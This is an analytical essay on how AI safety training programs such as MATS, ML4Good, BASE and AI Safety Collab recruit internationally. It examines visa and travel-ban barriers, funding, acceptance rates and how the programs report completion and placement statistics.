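MATS now arranges J-1 exchange visas for participants from abroad. Its current *Frequently asked questions* gives early to mid-November as the date for winter 2027 offers and 19 January as the start date, which leaves nine to eleven weeks to get a visa. French and Japanese citizens need a J-1 visa too, so the change has probably narrowed the gap between them and people from other countries, though waiting times still vary between consulates. MATS hasn't explained the change, but the stipend, now $1,600 a week, is a likely reason, because business visitors may not receive a stipend in the United States, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Questionnaire Instructions for Foreign Scholars*.

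According to MIT's *How do I get a J-1 visa stamp*, since 15 September 2026 the United States has admitted J-1 exchange visitors only until a fixed end date, usually the one on their program form. A fellow who comes for 12 weeks and then gets a place in the 6- or 12-month extension may need new permission to stay, or may have to do the extension from London or home.

With a few exceptions, nationals of 38 countries currently can't get a J-1 visa. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals*, on 1 January 2026 it stopped issuing almost every kind of visa to nationals of 19 countries, including Iran, Sudan, Syria and Burma, and to people travelling on Palestinian Authority documents. For another 19, including Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania and Venezuela, the ban covers visitor, student and exchange visas. Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Expands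 Travel Ban to 36 Countries* lists all 38, despite its title, and adds Turkmenistan, but according to Santa Monica College's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the ban on Turkmenistan now applies only to immigrants. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) also describes a pause on immigrant visas for 75 countries, which never affected the J-1 and which a judge struck down in August 2026.

The ban is based on nationality, so a Nigerian student in Germany can't go to Berkeley for MATS, although her German classmates can. NAFSA's *Statutory Bases for Travel Bans and Restrictions* lists the main exceptions: people who already held a valid visa, permanent residents of the United States, and dual nationals who travel on another country's passport.

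London remains an alternative, but MATS doesn't help with UK visas, so people who can't get into the UK either would have to take part remotely. In *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, MATS offered remote places to "exceptional candidates" case by case, and it now says the decision depends mainly on the mentor. An applicant in Lagos may need to be stronger than one in Lyon, or find a mentor willing to work remotely. Since MATS publishes no applicant figures by country, we can't tell how many people the rules exclude or discourage.

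### ML4Good

ML4Good runs eight-day residential bootcamps in AI safety and chooses people by where they live, regardless of citizenship. Its 2026 application form asks people to choose a bootcamp in their own region, to reduce travel and build local communities. *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May* is by an Indian participant who lives in Germany and found the bootcamp on the 80,000 Hours job board.

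The French group EffiSciences started ML4Good in 2022. By 2025 it had spread to Switzerland, Germany, the UK, Brazil, Colombia and Italy, according to *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp*. Carolina Oliveira, who was then helping to run ML4Good, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that she thought the first participants had mostly been students at the founder's university. She said ML4Good later began to recruit professionals as well, partly because they are easier to place in jobs.

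Oliveira said each round drew 130 to 150 applications. Staff interviewed about 40 applicants and accepted about 20, or 13% to 15%. The rate was higher if two bootcamps sometimes shared one round of applications. The interviews took about 15 minutes and mostly covered motivation and plans, because language models had made written applications harder to judge. ML4Good planned 12 bootcamps for 2025, which would total about 240 participants.

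Running a bootcamp in a region doesn't by itself bring in new people. Oliveira called marketing a "huge pain point", because ML4Good had trouble finding motivated people outside its existing circles. ML4Good (2026) also asks for people who have already taken a first step, such as BlueDot's course or a university group's events. ML4Good asks applicants how they heard of the program but has not published the answers.

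Tuition, food and accommodation at ML4Good's bootcamps are free, but participants pay for their own travel. ML4Good offers some help to people who need it, capped at €180 each in 2025. That would cover many journeys within Europe, but probably not a long flight across South America. A bootcamp cost about €30,000 on average, or €1,500 per participant. Paying each participant €300 for travel would raise the cost by €6,000, or a fifth. ML4Good could judge whether this was worthwhile by counting the people who turned down a place because of the fare, but it has published no such count.

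ML4Good names organisations that alumni have joined, including the UK AI Security Institute, the European Commission and the Future of Life Institute, but doesn't give the number of alumni at any of them. The list also includes MATS, where alumni may have been fellows rather than employees. Oliveira said applicants agree to complete surveys after the bootcamp but there was otherwise little follow-up. She also said the founder had tried hackathons, online courses and talks, and found bootcamps the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full time. ML4Good doesn't appear to have published the survey results or the numbers behind this comparison.

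### The Global AI Safety Fellowship

Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship is aimed more widely, at "exceptional STEM talent worldwide". Fellows are fully funded to work in person at an AI safety organisation for three to six months. Impact Academy's *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025* invited applications until 31 December 2024, to be assessed as they arrived. Impact Academy also asked readers to refer candidates and, in its original announcement, advertised for "Talent Identification Advisors" to help find them. This is closer to headhunting than anything MATS or ARENA describes, and it could reach people who don't read AI safety forums.

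Neither announcement includes the number of applicants, fellows or later jobs, and Impact Academy doesn't appear to have published them elsewhere. It calls the fellowship a placement and says that fellows may be able to continue full time afterwards if both sides are happy, so a figure for "fellows placed" could include everyone who started. It would be more useful to know how many stayed on at their host organisation or found another safety job. Because the work is in person, a worldwide search can also find people who are unable to take up the place under the host country's immigration rules.

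### Black in AI Safety and Ethics

Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) began in autumn 2025 and recruits Black researchers and people who want to help build the field. BASE's launch pitch to donors gives early recruitment figures, most of them from LinkedIn. In its first two months, BASE received more than 400 expressions of interest in its fellowship and more than 50 applications from prospective mentors. When it opened applications on 16 December, the announcement drew more than 59,000 views and more than 50 applications in one day.

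BASE planned to admit 20 to 40 fellows for 12 weeks, with four weeks of training followed by eight weeks on a mentored research project. According to BASE's *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, a later funding appeal, its technical director trained 20 fellows in the first cohort. BASE hasn't published the final number of applications. If it admitted only those 20, the acceptance rate was below 40%, because more people must have applied after the first day. Dividing 20 by the 400 expressions of interest gives 5%, but many of those people may never have applied.

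Money probably affected who could take part. The original budget of about $351,000 included $4,800 for each of 30 fellows, or $20 an hour for 20 hours a week. BASE wrote that it could run a smaller version with at least $260,000, but it later reported raising about $15,000 over 12 months. Even if all of this had gone to the 20 fellows, each would have received $750, so most must have worked largely without pay or on a shorter program than planned. People who need a wage are less likely to accept such a place, and they may be some of the people BASE most wants to reach.

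Before it started, BASE set targets for at least 80% of fellows to finish, at least 70% to complete a project and publish something, and at least 60% to move on to a further opportunity. These opportunities include jobs, internships and other fellowships such as MATS and SPAR, so BASE could meet the last target without any fellow finding a job. It has not published the first cohort's results for any of these targets.

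BASE now also teaches ARENA's curriculum online at weekends to a group of 20. It plans a course for another 20 starting in February, with some sessions in person at FAR Labs in Berkeley. One of its weekly reading groups meets at a time that suits West and East Africa, so some members probably live there. They can join the online sessions, but Nigerian and Tanzanian members can't get a visa to attend those in Berkeley.

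### AI Safety Collab and its 63% completion rate

AI Safety Collab, a project of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), recruits through local groups. It gives each group an application template and advertising materials, and the group advertises in its own area. Groups can also pay for online advertisements. Where participants live therefore depends largely on which cities have an active group. After recruitment, the project shares facilitators and administration among the groups.

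AIS Collab Germany's unfinished report lists where 234 participants in the 2025 round lived. London had 32, Paris 15, Berlin 12, Moscow 10 and Bengaluru 9. Four cities in what the organisers called "traditionally underrepresented regions" (Abuja, Kigali, Bishkek and Almaty) had nine participants in total. MATS, BlueDot and ARENA have published nothing comparable. The round accepted 312 of its 372 applicants (84%), so the makeup of the cohort depended more on who applied, and on the groups that reached them, than on selection.

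In January 2025, Evander H., gergo and ENAIS (2025), in *AI Safety Collab 2025*, advertised a completion rate of 63% "in recent cohorts". The German figures for two earlier rounds show where this number probably came from:

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least one session | 63 | 60 |
| Completed | 30 | 38 |
| Completed, as a share of those who attended | 48% | 63% |
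| Completed, as a share of applicants | 25% | 46% |

The 63% completion rate matches summer 2024 alone and excludes applicants who never attended. Across both rounds, 55% of attendees and 34% of applicants completed the course. The organisers did not define completion, but it can't have required attending to the end. Attendance in summer 2024 finished at around 48%, or about 29 of the 60 people, so about nine of the 38 counted as completing the course must have missed the last session.

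The advertised satisfaction rating of 8.9 out of 10 is also doubtful. The only 8.9 in the German report is winter participants' rating of the sense of community. When asked whether they would recommend the course, participants gave it about 7.8 in winter and 7 in summer.

For winter 2026, AI Safety Collab advertised a lower completion rate, 54%, for recent cohorts. The drop may reflect a change in counting rather than a worse course. Before 2025, the organisers counted people as active only if they attended a session. They now count everyone who has a place in a group, including people who never attend, which would lower the rate. The course also now has four weeks of discussion instead of eight, which should raise it.

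A small deposit may help more. The Australian course in *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* returned its deposit, plus 15 Australian dollars, to everyone who attended at least 10 of 14 sessions and finished a project. Nineteen of its 21 participants did so. They had also passed a more selective application, so their completion rate can't be attributed to the deposit alone.

### First courses and research jobs

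None of these programs has published data that would show whether it changes who gets research jobs. AI Safety Collab's organisers reported that about a quarter of participants planned a career in AI safety, but only 18 people answered the survey in winter 2023 and eight in summer 2024, so the summer figure represents two people. The organisers recommended a follow-up survey after three months but have not published one.

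The data show that the programs bring people to a first course. About half of AI Safety Collab's survey respondents in winter 2023, and about a quarter in summer 2024, said they would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. Only people who stayed long enough to receive the survey could answer, and those who enjoyed a course may underestimate the chance that they would have found another.

People usually need to take more steps between a first course and a research job, and the barriers that a regional or online program removes can return at each one. BASE hopes that its fellows will go on to programs like MATS. A fellow in Atlanta can do so if a mentor wants her, while an equally good fellow in Lagos would probably have to work remotely or arrange her own entry to the UK. ML4Good's European alumni have an easier route, since London and Brussels both have jobs in the field, although EU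 citizens now need a visa to work in London. A single placement rate for all BASE fellows would hide the difference between those in Africa and those in the United States, so BASE should publish a rate for each group.

*2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* reports BlueDot's search of its 2022 participants' public profiles, a method that takes little effort. ML4Good is large enough to do the same, and the roughly 20 people per round whom it interviews and then rejects would make a good comparison group. Over a year of 12 bootcamps, each group would have about 240 people. If around 30% of them entered the field, ML4Good could reliably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points between the groups.

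### Separate recruitment and open competition

To justify recruiting separately, BASE told donors that many of the researchers it had found were outside the AI safety and effective altruism networks, that funders were unlikely to select them, and that without a fellowship aimed at them, they would probably work on AI capabilities in industry. It also argued that safety teams with similar backgrounds risk making the same mistakes, and that an international agreement on AI would need experts from Africa and Latin America.

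The first argument depends on whether BASE reaches people other programs miss. The 400 expressions of interest suggest it might, especially since MATS advertised mostly within the AI safety community in 2023. But some of the 400 may already have applied to MATS or SPAR. BASE could find out by asking them. BASE's claim that they would otherwise work on capabilities is a guess about people who had not yet started the program.

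The argument about similar mistakes is plausible, but BASE trains its fellows with ARENA's and BlueDot's materials, so they learn much the same account of the risks as everyone else. Its plan to study how models fail on underrepresented data would do more to bring in new questions. The argument about international agreements doesn't require anyone to get a research job. A Kenyan official who takes one good course and later helps negotiate a treaty would be a success, even though she wouldn't count as a placement.

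MATS's calls for applications also invite people whom other programs overlook, but through one open competition. This lets mentors compare everyone who applies and spend their limited time on the people they consider strongest. An open competition can also produce an international cohort. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, a three-month fellowship in Cape Town accepted about one in 100 applicants, implying roughly 1,000 applications for 10 places. Its fellows came from eight countries, including South Africa, India, Brazil and Sudan. A Sudanese citizen without a second passport or an existing visa could not have taken up a place at a program in Berkeley.

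An open competition can only compare the people who apply, and MATS's mentors tended to prefer applicants with ties to the field. MATS's figures on race are too small and incomplete to show whether Black applicants do worse. Separate programs could help by preparing people for the open competition, as BASE intends to do. Kidd seems to agree, since he sits on BASE's advisory board and gave $10,000 of the $15,000 it raised. MATS already asks applicants about their earlier AI safety activities, so it could probably count how many took part in BASE or ML4Good and how many of those its mentors ranked.
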